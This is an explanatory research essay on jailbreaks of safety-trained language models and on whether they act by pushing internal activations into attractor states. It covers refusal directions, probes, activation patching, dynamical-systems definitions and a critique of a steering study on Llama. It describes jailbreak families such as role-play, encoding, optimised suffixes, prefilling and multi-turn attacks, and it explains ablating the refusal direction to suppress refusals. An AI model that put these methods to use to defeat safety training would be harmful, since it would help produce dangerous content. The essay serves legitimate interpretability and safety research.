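# Are jailbreaks best understood as pushing activations into attractor states?

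## What happens inside a model when it refuses, and how can we look?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained language model to comply with a request it would refuse if asked plainly, such as a request for help with a violent crime. Users keep finding such prompts despite the training. To learn why they work, researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving the prompt and producing the first word of its answer. One proposal is that jailbreaks push these activations into an attractor, a stable state that many different starting points lead to. To evaluate this proposal, we need to understand how a model computes, what refusal looks like in its activations, and which methods can distinguish causes from correlations.

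### A grid of vectors

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split differs between models. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer computes a contribution and adds it to what was there:

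h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector that enters layer l, and f_l is what that layer adds to it. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. The first part of f_l, attention, brings in information from other token positions. The second part, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, then processes each position separately.

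The short formula leaves out something that matters a good deal for jailbreaks. Attention in these models is causal: a position can draw on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. For position i the update is really

h(l+1, i) = h(l, i) + f_l(h(l, 1), …, h(l, i))

and nothing to the right of i appears in it. After the last layer the model converts the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

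The internal state for a prompt is a grid, with one column per token and one row per layer. Each cell holds a vector. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026, *MicroLens*), so a forty-token prompt fills 1,360 cells with about 3.5 million numbers. A layer trajectory is one column followed from bottom to top. If a researcher changes one cell, the change can spread only to higher rows, in the same column or in columns further right. "The activation" of a jailbreak refers to the vector in a chosen cell, and choosing a different cell can give a different answer.

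### Where refusal comes from

A chat program sends the model more than the user typed. It wraps the message in a template, with markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The template tokens after the request are the same for every prompt, but the vectors at those tokens are not, because attention has filled them with information from everything before. That makes them a convenient place to compare prompts that otherwise have no words in common. The last of them is also where the model predicts the first token of its answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports strong safety signals at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and other families. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, as Anthropic's researchers wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread (2025), features for harmful requests often become active on the new-line tokens between the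 request and the assistant's turn. (A feature, in this usage, is a component of the activations that responds to some recognisable kind of input.)

A model learns to refuse mostly during the training that follows its main run on general text. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals, and then add a stage that rewards better answers over worse ones. For example, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) include safety examples from three public collections in the first stage. Their second stage is direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the fine-tuned features for harmful requests receive input from many narrower features for harmful content that the model had already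 formed on general text.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which presents informal results, traces one refusal through such a chain. The prompt was a failed jailbreak about explosives. Features for the topic fed features for harmful requests and refusal, and these raised the score of "I", the first word of the refusal. But features for *making* a device played almost no part, and the model still refused when the researchers changed the verb to make the question harmless. The early harmful-request features traced back largely to error nodes, the part of the computation that the method cannot break down, so even this plain refusal is only partly understood.

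A pattern found in the activations of a single model could easily be specific to that training run. Chang and colleagues pretrained models on 25 datasets, with three runs per dataset, and made two models from each run using identical safety training. They tested the resulting 150 models on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984, but the correlation fell to 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data. Models from different pretraining runs shared the same most effective attack template in only 27% of pairs. These models are small, with at most a billion parameters, and the study measured their behaviour, not their activations.

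### What jailbreaks do to the text

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, define a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful request P into a new prompt T(P). The attack succeeds if the model's answer fulfils the intent of P. The judge compares the answer with P because T(P) may no longer resemble it. *SoK* sorts attacks into seven families by mechanism, but for a question about activations it is more useful to sort them by which columns of the grid they alter.

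Role-play attacks place the request in a fictional scene or ask the model to adopt a persona without rules. Text before the request can change the activations at the request's tokens. Encoding attacks replace those tokens by rewriting the request in a cipher, program code or a language that safety training covered poorly, so the words that would normally trigger a refusal never appear in the input.

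Optimised suffixes are strings added after the request. A search algorithm finds them, often using the model's own gradients, and they are frequently gibberish. Because attention is causal, a suffix cannot change the vectors at the request's tokens, so any effect has to arise at the suffix and the template tokens after it.

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues a text that has already begun to comply. Nothing changes at any token position in the prompt, including the template. Xu and colleagues exclude prefilling from their survey as an external manipulation. In a related attack, the prompt itself makes the model open its reply with an affirmative phrase. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) lists this attack under prefix injection.

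Multi-turn attacks spread the request over a conversation in which each turn looks mild and the model's earlier replies become context for later turns. Many-shot attacks create a similar build-up within one long prompt by including many demonstrations.

It would be a little surprising if all of these did the same thing inside the model.

### The refusal direction

Most work on the inside of refusal starts from a simple subtraction. Choose a layer and a token position, average the vectors there over many harmful prompts, average them over many harmless ones, and take the difference:

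r = mean(h on harmful prompts) − mean(h on harmless prompts)

This is the refusal direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a candidate direction at each layer and each template position after the request. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate prompts while disturbing other behaviour least.

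For example, suppose each vector has two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful prompts give (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5), and two harmless ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The difference between the means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is (0.6, 0.8). A new vector's score is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the unit vector. The harmful mean scores 7 and the harmless mean scores 2.

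Now suppose two jailbreaks produce vectors at (6, −1) and (−2, 5). Both score 2.8 on the refusal direction, close to the harmless mean's score, so we would expect the model to answer both. Yet they lie 10 units apart, twice the distance between the harmful and harmless means. A low score on the refusal direction therefore shows that a vector has left the refusing side, but not that different jailbreaks lead to the same place.

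What the direction represents depends on the token and layer at which one measures it. Models usually refuse harmful prompts, so the subtraction mixes harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by examining harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the request, the vectors grouped by whether the request was harmful, while at the last template token they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that in Llama-3.1-8B the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in the late layers.

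### Reading the grid

Lincroft and colleagues divide the field's tools into observational ones, which read a model's state without changing it, and interventional ones, which change the state and watch the output. Observational tools can show only that something in the activations correlates with refusal.

The plainest of them is the linear probe, a classifier trained on activations:

p = σ(w · h + b)

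The weights w and the offset b come from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, trained linear and non-linear probes on 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods to tell successful attempts from failed ones. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the vector, but not that later layers use it. The information also may not be what the label suggests. If a few methods supply most of the successes, a probe can score well by detecting the method. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 2,561 points in general position in any way, so a perfect score on the training prompts is not evidence that the probe works, and it has to be judged on prompts it has not seen.

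Researchers often picture activation vectors by projecting them into two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction u₁ along which the vectors vary most, then the direction u₂, at right angles to u₁, along which they vary most. It plots each vector h at the coordinates u₁ · (h − mean) and u₂ · (h − mean). t-SNE instead arranges points so that near neighbours in the full space stay near each other. Both methods help people notice groups, but the plots can mislead. PCA ranks directions by variance, and the largest variance may come from prompt length or format. Two paths that meet in the plot may be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out. In a t-SNE plot, the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them are not reliable measures of distance. With either method, if someone fits the axes afresh at every layer, successive plots cannot show whether points moved closer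 together.

Different kinds of jailbreak can look the same, depending on which axes researchers choose. Chua and colleagues plotted three kinds of successful jailbreak on a harmfulness axis and a refusal axis. A persona attack and a code-based attack both scored low on refusal, but the persona prompts still scored high on harmfulness and the code prompts did not.

The logit lens turns vectors into words. A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) recounts. It takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the steps that the model normally applies only after the last one:

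p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling and W is the matrix that scores the vocabulary. The output is the next-token prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer. On the last template token, we can look for the layer where the opening word of a refusal becomes the top prediction. This method is crude in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) showed that the logit lens favours some words over others until the end of the network, and proposed learning a correction for each layer. The opening word can also be ambiguous, since "I" can begin either a refusal or a helpful answer.

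A word that the lens can read may also have no effect on the model's answer. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it for the capital of the state or country that contains a given city. The lens could read the name of the state or country both at the city's token and at the position of the answer. Swapping the name for another at the city's token could redirect the answer in 92–98% of cases, but the model did not use the name at the answer position. The lens output did not show which of the two positions mattered.

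### Changing the grid

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how much of r is added. In the two-number example, α = 1 moves the harmless mean (2, 1) to the harmful mean (5, 5). A related edit, ablation, removes a vector's component along r. Arditi and colleagues tried both edits on 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Adding the refusal direction at a single layer, at all token positions, made the models refuse harmless requests. Removing it at every layer and position largely stopped them from refusing harmful ones. They concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal.

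That is causal evidence, which is much stronger than what a probe provides. But an edit at every position cannot show at which cell refusal is normally settled. The strength of the edit also matters. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, warn that too small a push may change nothing and too large a one can produce nonsense, because the activations no longer resemble any the model computes by itself. Two edits can also produce the same refusal by different routes. Zhao and colleagues could make models refuse harmless requests by steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction. But when they had the models answer whether the request could cause harm, steering along harmfulness flipped the answer, while steering along refusal generally left it unchanged.

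Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers choose two prompts that lead to different behaviour, run the model on the first and save its activations, then run it on the second while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved one. They record how the output changes and repeat the process for other layers and positions.

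The direction of copying determines what the experiment can show. If copying a vector from the plain, refused request into the jailbreak run brings refusal back, that vector was *sufficient* to restore it. If copying a vector from the jailbreak run into the refused run breaks refusal, the vector it replaced was *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If refusal needs two signals at once, corrupting either one in the refused run ends refusal, but restoring only one in the jailbreak run does nothing. If either signal is enough alone, restoring one brings refusal back, but corrupting one changes nothing. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Some components compensate when others fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect.

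This method works best on prompts that match token for token, but a jailbreak may be ten times as long as the request it disguises. Kumar and Ahuja pair the template tokens one to one and repeat or skip vectors from the plain request until the lengths match. They call this scheme arbitrary, but the alternatives they tried gave similar results. Results from late layers also need caution. Copying the whole vector at the last template token after the last layer also copies the prediction of the first answer token, whatever the prompts were, so success there is uninformative.

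*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretations of patching results. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between two logits, because layers add to the logits, while probabilities respond nonlinearly. Suppose a model has only two possible first tokens, one refusing and one complying. An edit that adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of complying can raise the probability of complying from 0.2% to 1.8%, or from 27% to 73%, depending on where it started. A steady increase in the logit difference can therefore look like a sudden switch from refusing to complying when measured as a probability, even if the model has no boundary between stable states.

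## What would have to be true for a jailbreak to be an attractor state?

The term "attractor" comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems and reached jailbreak research through neuroscience. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define a dynamical system as a set of variables and the rules for how they change over time. The system's state is the values of those variables at one moment, and an attractor is a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. Chia and Pan (2025), in *Probing Latent Subspaces in LLM for AI Security*, applied the idea to language models, proposing that activations settle into a safe or a jailbroken state, with a barrier in between.

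The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point. A fixed point is a state that the system's rules leave unchanged, and it is stable if nearby states move towards it. The starting states that end at an attractor form its basin, and a boundary separates one basin from the next. A ball rolling with friction over hilly ground comes to rest on a valley floor, which is an attractor, and the ridge between two valleys is the boundary. A pass on that ridge is a saddle, a fixed point that the ball rolls towards along the ridge but away from on either side. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) calls a state metastable if it holds a system for a very long time without being an attractor, like a dent in the hillside that holds the ball until a gust of wind eventually knocks it out.

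### Two basins in one number

A single number is enough to show how this works. Let x be a model's leaning, positive for complying and negative for refusing, and let every layer apply the same rule:

x(l+1) = x(l) + 0.5(x(l) − x(l)³)

The bracket is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so these are the fixed points. Near a fixed point, each step multiplies a small deviation by the slope of the rule, which is 1.5 − 1.5x². At 0 the slope is 1.5, so deviations grow by half at every step and the point is unstable. At 1 and −1 the slope is 0, and small deviations vanish almost at once.

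A state that starts at 0.1 moves through 0.15, 0.22, 0.33, 0.47, 0.66, 0.85 and 0.97 to reach 0.998 in eight steps. A state that starts at −0.1 mirrors this path and reaches −0.998, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 to about 2. States that start at 0.9 and 0.7 are also 0.2 apart, but they lie in the same basin, and their gap shrinks to 0.0007 in three steps.

Now take a purely additive model, in which each layer adds an amount that does not depend on x:

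x(l+1) = x(l) + b(l)

Suppose the amounts b(l) cancel out over the layers, and we read the answer from the sign of x at the end. A start at −0.1 ends at −0.1, and the model refuses. If we raise the start by 0.2, it ends at 0.1 and the model complies. The answer flips as it does in the cubic map, but the two runs stay 0.2 apart at every layer. So do runs that start at 0.9 and 0.7. A flipped answer therefore does not show that there is a basin. However reliably steering works, we can't tell this model from the cubic map using experiments that record only whether the model refused.

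A growing gap between two starting points is not enough to show separate basins either. Gaps must grow between points on opposite sides of a boundary and shrink between points on the same side. If each layer multiplies x by 1.5, starts at 0.1 and −0.1 end at about 2.6 and −2.6, but starts at 0.9 and 0.7 move apart by the same factor even though both are on the same side of zero.

A running sum can have basins if the amount added at each step depends on the current state, as it does in the cubic map. The amount a transformer layer adds to the residual stream also depends on the current state, so the fact that the stream is a running sum does not rule out basins.

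### Why layers do not fit the definition

By definition, states flow to an attractor *eventually*, but a forward pass ends after a fixed number of layers. Farid puts that number between 6 and about 100 and concludes that attractors over depth need finite-time versions. In the cubic map, a state that starts at 0.001 is in the basin of 1 but reaches only 0.026 after eight steps. With so few steps, a metastable state that holds a path for thirty layers is practically equivalent to an attractor. A path that slows down near a saddle can also look as if it has reached an attractor. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, searched simplified versions of four models for directions at which the residual stream would stop turning. Of 140 candidates, 116 were saddles and only 8 were attractors, though the simplification leaves out most of what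 other tokens contribute.

The layers also differ from one another, so a fixed point of layer 10 need not be one of layer 11. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobian of every layer in three models, which is the matrix that describes how a tiny change in a layer's input changes its output. The overlap between the directions one layer writes to most strongly and those the next layer reads from most strongly was about as small as it would be for random directions. They ran each layer on one token at a time, so this result leaves out attention to the rest of a prompt. Some theorems show that tokens cluster as depth increases, but they concern idealised models that use the same attention weights in every layer. *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* (2026) lists as an open question how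 much of this structure survives when the weights vary.

Another difficulty is that the vectors get longer with depth. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) therefore divides each one by its length before comparing layers. But this can make two vectors appear to converge when the layer has only added the same vector to both and corrected nothing. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart and at right angles. If a layer adds (9, 9) to both, they are still 1.41 apart, but the angle between them drops from 90° to 6°.

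Khona and Fiete also assume that nothing outside the system is driving it towards some of its attractors and away from others. This assumption does not hold for a single column of the grid, because attention brings in information from the rest of the prompt at every layer. A column may stay in a jailbroken region because attention keeps bringing in information from the jailbreak text. Treating the whole row of vectors as the state would remove this outside input, but rows for prompts of different lengths, such as 40 and 400 tokens, are not points in the same space.

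That leaves the template tokens, which every prompt shares. In models such as Llama, which encode position inside attention, the column of the last template token starts with the same vector whatever the user wrote. Paths in this column diverge as attention brings in information from the prompt, and only then could they converge. A basin in this column therefore has to be a region at some middle layer, because all paths start from the same state at the bottom of the network.

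A nearly linear step can still have separate basins when repeated. This matters because *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites earlier work in which the representations at adjacent layers match almost perfectly under a linear map. An exactly linear map can't have two separate attracting points, since every point on the line between two fixed points would also be fixed. But a straight line fitted to one step of the cubic map, with x spread evenly from −1 to 1, accounts for 98.8% of the variance, and repeating the step still produces two basins because the small remainder adds up.

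### A substitute for finite depth

A usable definition has to drop "for ever" and "fixed point" and keep the shrinking and growing of gaps. Choose a token position, an earlier layer a and a later layer b. For two runs of the model, let d be the distance between their vectors at a layer and n the typical length of vectors there. Then

C = [d(b) / n(b)] / [d(a) / n(a)]

is the change in their gap relative to vector size. A basin between layers a and b would be a region at layer a such that C is well below 1 for pairs inside it and well above 1 for pairs on opposite sides of its edge. Over three steps of the cubic map, ignoring the correction for length, C is about 0.003 for the pair 0.9 and 0.7 and 3.3 for the pair 0.1 and −0.1. Because of cases like the (9, 9) example, where C falls to 0.07 with no correction at all, the plain distance d(b)/d(a) should be reported next to it.

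Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They move an activation around a circle, keeping its length constant, send every point on the circle through a few layers, and measure how fast the output changes with the angle. They define a basin as a stretch of the circle where the output changes more slowly than it does on either side. By this measure, they find a refusal basin and a compliance basin in Llama 3 8B Instruct. But because the definition is relative, points in a basin may still spread out, only less than their neighbours do. The result is evidence of stable regions, but they would be basins in the stricter sense only if C were below 1.

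### Captured or escaped

"The jailbreak pushes the model into an attractor" can mean two things. In the capture version, compliance has its own basin, and many kinds of jailbreak push the model's activations into it. The cubic map models this version.

In the escape version, only refusal has a basin. A jailbreak moves the activations out of it, and no other attractor holds them afterward. A toy model of escape applies the cubic rule when x is negative and leaves x unchanged otherwise. Starting points at −0.9 and −0.7 still converge, while 0.9 and 0.7 stay 0.2 apart. This version requires fewer assumptions, and it may fit the training history better because refusal is learned late in training, which makes it more likely than the jailbroken state to be an attractor.

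*Escaping Alignment* (2026) builds an escape model for attacks that simply try many times. It postulates a safe and an unsafe basin and gives each attempt a chance of success of

p = e^(−α − η/T)

where α is a base barrier that depends on the request, η is a random extra barrier and T acts as a temperature. If the exponent comes to −3, one attempt works about 5% of the time, and sixty independent attempts work at least once about 95% of the time. The basins are an assumption of the model, however. Any process with a 5% failure rate would give way after sixty attempts, with or without a barrier, so success through repetition is not evidence for one.

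"Pushes" is ambiguous in a related way. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study models that write an answer by filling in masked tokens over many rounds. They distinguish attacks that disguise the starting state from attacks that intervene midway and force the process across the barrier. In an ordinary language model, a jailbreak prompt looks like a disguised start if the state is the whole row. If the state is only the last template column, where all prompts start alike, the prompt is a push that arrives through attention. Steering is a push under either definition, which is one reason to be careful about using a steered model as a stand-in for a jailbroken one.

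Bach and colleagues place a state in the safe basin when a safe output is more likely than a harmful one. By that definition, every successful jailbreak must end on the harmful side, whatever the dynamics are. This definition may well be useful for detecting attacks, but it cannot show whether the basins exist.

### Four tests

Khona and Fiete name three signatures of attractors in real, noisy systems: the states stay within a small part of the space, they return there after a disturbance, and they remain there without outside input. These signatures and the two versions of the hypothesis lead to four tests of whether a jailbreak is an attractor state.

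**Convergence.** Activations from different jailbreak prompts would have to move closer together over the layers. This is close to what "attractor" means in neuroscience. *Neural Dynamics Underlying False Alarms in Extrastriate Cortex* describes an attractor as a common state on which many initial conditions converge. Balaguer-Ballester, Lapish and colleagues wrote in *Attracting Dynamics of Frontal Cortex Ensembles during Memory-Guided Decision-Making* (2011) that theorists had often proposed such convergence but direct support for it had been sparse.

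Testing for an attractor in a language model requires controls, because activations can converge for reasons unrelated to jailbreaking. When Fernando and Guitchounts chained the Jacobians of all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small change to the first layer's input ended up almost entirely within about seven effective directions, out of 4,096. Differences between two prompts in the other directions become negligible by comparison, whether or not either prompt is a jailbreak. Successful jailbreaks therefore have to converge more than failed jailbreaks, refused requests and harmless prompts do. Convergence in the last few layers is also weak evidence, because two prompts whose answers open with the same word will have similar activations there for that reason alone.

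For a jailbreak to be an attractor state, later layers would have to undo small pushes away from it. *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* contrasts a network with attractor dynamics, which restores its earlier state after a small disturbance, with independent neurons, which keep the change. This contrast holds only for pushes away from the attractor. If the attractor is a line or a surface, a push along it also persists. An experiment should therefore push activations along the refusal direction, towards the supposed boundary, and not only in random directions that later layers may ignore. It should also check that the activation vector itself recovers, because backup components can restore the model's answer while the vector remains displaced.

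A model may seem not to recover from a push to its activations because too few layers remain for the recovery to show. In the recordings behind *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, a distractor pushed neural activity off its path, and the deviation then shrank roughly exponentially with a time constant of about 200 milliseconds. The memory delays lasted one to four seconds, or 5 to 20 time constants. Suppose a 32-layer model recovered exponentially with a constant of ten layers. A push with twenty layers left would shrink to 14% of its original size. With only five layers left, it would still be at 61%, and the model would seem not to recover.

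The **threshold** test is whether the outcome stays flat and then flips sharply as the push grows. From a start at −0.3 in the cubic map, a push of 0.2 ends near −1 and a push of 0.4 ends near 1. In the additive model, the same pushes end at −0.1 and 0.1. If we record only whether the model refused, both models flip at exactly 0.3, so the test has to use a graded measure such as a logit difference. Even then, it is the weakest of the four tests, because anything in the network that saturates can produce an S-shaped curve. Stronger evidence would be a push that fails because it is too large. In the cubic map, a push that carries x to 1.8 lands at −0.22 on the next step, and the state then settles back into refusal at −1. Finlayson and colleagues likewise expect steering to fail when it carries an activation past the intended basin.

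**Capture** would mean that the model is hard to bring back once it is in the jailbroken state. In the cubic map, a start at −0.1 needs a push of just over 0.1 to cross the boundary. Once later steps have carried the state close to 1, bringing it back takes a push about ten times as large. In the additive model, the push needed is 0.1 in both directions. But leaving also takes a larger push than entering in the map that multiplies by 1.5, which has no attractor away from zero. So the experimenter has to measure the push relative to vector length, and the result is much stronger evidence if the recovery test also succeeds. Ideally the experimenter would also cut off attention to the jailbreak text, to check that the state holds without it.

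### What each account predicts

The attractor account has at least two simpler rivals. On the *linear-suppression* account, a jailbreak lowers the activation's score along the refusal direction, and later layers respond in proportion to that score. This account builds on experiments by Arditi and colleagues that added and removed that direction. On the *attention-diversion* account, the jailbreak text draws attention away from the harmful words, so less information about harm reaches the template tokens.

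| Test | Capture by a compliance basin | Escape from a refusal basin | Linear suppression | Attention diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Different jailbreaks draw together, near ordinary compliance | Refused prompts draw together; jailbreaks need not | Jailbreaks share a low refusal score and otherwise stay apart | Jailbreaks share a weak harm signal and otherwise stay apart |
| Recovery | Later layers undo small pushes on both sides | Later layers undo small pushes on the refusing side only | Pushes persist | Pushes at the template tokens persist |
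| Threshold (logit difference) | Flat, a jump, then flat again | Flat, a jump, then a steady rise | A steady change throughout | An S-shaped curve as attention shifts between texts |
| Capture | Bringing the model back takes more than jailbreaking it did | Bringing it back takes less than dislodging a settled refusal | The same push works in either direction | Refusal returns once the harm signal arrives, if enough layers remain |

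These predictions assume each account in a pure form, but real models are probably mixtures. Attention diversion yields an S-shaped curve because attention weights come from a softmax, so they shift smoothly from one text to the other and level off at both ends. An experiment that finds only a threshold therefore doesn't rule out attention diversion. Recovery best distinguishes the basin accounts from the other two, and what happens on the complying side distinguishes capture from escape.

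### Four things called a basin

Writers on jailbreaks use "basin" for regions in at least four different spaces, and evidence about basins in one space is only weak evidence about basins in the others. Everything above concerns basins over *layers*, where the state is a set of activations and each step is one layer of a single forward pass.

A basin can also exist in the *generation* process. Here the state is the text so far. The model adds a token, and the whole network runs again with the same weights, possibly thousands of times, so "repeated application of the same rule" describes generation much better than it describes layers. But the text only gets longer, so, as Farid notes, the process never returns to an earlier state, and claims about loops and attractors hold only if we consider just the recent tokens. The basins in *Escaping Alignment* and in the work on diffusion models are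 of this kind.

Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, look for basins in the space of prompts rather than activations. They place prompts on a 25-by-25 grid according to how indirect the request is and how much authority the speaker claims, then use a search algorithm to look for the prompt in each cell that draws the most harmful answer. A basin is a connected region where the harm score exceeds 0.5. The score exceeded 0.5 in 370 of the 394 cells that the search filled for Llama-3-8B, 146 of 227 for GPT-OSS-20B, and none for GPT-5-Mini. These maps show that weaknesses can cover wide areas. But only the search algorithm moves one prompt towards another, and neighbouring prompts could produce harmful answers through quite different activations.

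Finally, there are basins over *weights*. Training adjusts a model's weights step by step to lower the loss, and a minimum's basin is the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. This is the most literal use of the term, since training repeats an update many thousands of times. These basins may help explain why safety training holds up or wears off under further fine-tuning, but a jailbreak prompt doesn't change the weights.

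## What did the study that proposed jailbreak attractors find?

Chia and Pan, of Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency, took the idea of jailbreak attractors from research on memory and decision-making in the brain. In the circuits they describe, neurons sustain a pattern of firing by feeding activity back to one another. A strong enough disturbance, such as a sudden sensory stimulus, can move the circuit from one stable pattern to another. In their analogy, the prompt is the stimulus that starts the activity, and a targeted push to the activations is the disturbance that moves the model from the safe state to the jailbroken one.

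The analogy is weakest where it relies on feedback, because each layer runs only once in a forward pass. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) lists stability analysis and Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast neighbouring paths separate or converge, among the usual tools for finding attractors in recurrent networks. Chia and Pan used neither. They tested whether activations carry a signal of the jailbroken state, whether a low-dimensional projection separates that state from the safe one, and whether pushing activations along the difference between the two states causes jailbreaks. All three could be true of a model without attractors.

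### Telling successful attacks from failed ones

The study used one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a public collection of jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord and other websites. Chia and Pan sampled 1,000 prompts labelled successful and 850 labelled failed, and appended malicious questions about cybersecurity. The original labels might not hold for Llama, so they ran the prompts through it and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. A "safe" prompt in this study is therefore a failed jailbreak attempt rather than a harmless question. This was sensible because it prevents a classifier from separating the two classes just by recognising the style of a jailbreak.

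For each prompt, the researchers recorded the activations before and after attention in every layer, just before the model produced its first output token. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on 80% of the data and tested it on the remaining 20%. Accuracy peaked at 69.4% for post-attention activations, in layer 9, and at 68.1% for pre-attention activations, in the final layer. As a control, they trained the same kind of classifier on embeddings of the jailbreak text from a small separate model, and it reached 56.4%.

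If each prompt counts once, the test set has 370 prompts and the standard error of these accuracies is about 2.4 percentage points. The 13-point lead over the text embeddings is too large to be sampling noise, but the difference between 69.4% and 68.1% could be, so there's little reason to think layer 9 is special. The text embeddings are also a fairly weak control. A model computes its activations from the text, so any information the classifier found in the activations was already in the text, and a better text classifier might have found it too.

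Two basins would normally make the classes easier to tell apart with depth, as in the cubic map. Here, post-attention accuracy never rose above its layer 9 value in the next 22 layers. This is only mild evidence against attractors, because noisy labels limit how accurate any classifier can be.

### From clusters to a push

To find a direction between the two states, Chia and Pan divided the layer 9 activations into four classes: safe and jailbroken, each before and after attention. They then projected the activations onto three axes chosen to separate these classes. They describe the technique only as dimensionality reduction with class labels, which fits linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard method that finds the axes along which labelled groups differ most relative to the spread within each group. LDA produces at most three axes for four classes.

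The projection's well-defined clusters could come from the method, which looks for the axes that best separate labelled groups. If every prompt supplied one vector before attention and one after it, the projection had 3,700 points to separate, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of this model's activations. With fewer points than dimensions, some set of axes will nearly always separate the classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. The classifier's accuracy on new prompts is a better guide, and the 69.4% it achieved indicates that the two states overlap a good deal.

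Chia and Pan subtracted the mean of the safe cluster from the mean of the jailbroken one, converted the result back to the full space to get a vector δ, and steered the model by adding αδ to the activations of safe prompts at layer 9. If the technique was LDA, δ was computed differently from the refusal direction, which is a plain difference between means, because LDA gives more weight to dimensions in which each class varies little. For example, if there are two dimensions, the class means differ by 1 in both, and the standard deviation within each class is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second, then the plain difference points along (1, 1) but the LDA direction is (1, 100). Steering along the LDA direction could easily produce activations that no real prompt produces.

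### Nine prompts out of 99

Chia and Pan ran the pushed model twice on safe prompts and kept the 99 prompts for which GPT-4o judged both replies to be jailbreaks. They then ran each of these prompts five more times with the push and ten times without it. The push significantly raised the share of jailbroken replies for nine of the 99 prompts (p < 0.05, one-sided Fisher's exact test).

This test asks how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Suppose the model complies in 4 of 5 pushed runs and 2 of 10 control runs, so 6 of the 15 runs are jailbreaks. If the push did nothing, any 6 of the 15 would be equally likely to be the jailbreaks. There are 5,005 ways to choose them, and 235 of these put at least four among the pushed runs, so p = 235/5,005, or about 0.047. One more jailbreak among the controls would raise p to 0.10. The samples are so small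 that only a few kinds of result can pass:

| Jailbreaks in 5 pushed runs | Most jailbreaks allowed in 10 control runs | p at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.042 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.022 |
| 2 or fewer | No result passes | – |

Chia and Pan report no correction for running 99 of these tests. Fisher's test is conservative with so few runs, so if the push had no effect, a prompt would pass the 0.05 threshold at most about 2% of the time, whatever its normal rate of compliance. We would therefore expect at most about two false positives. Nine prompts passed, which is well above that, so the push probably did affect some of them.

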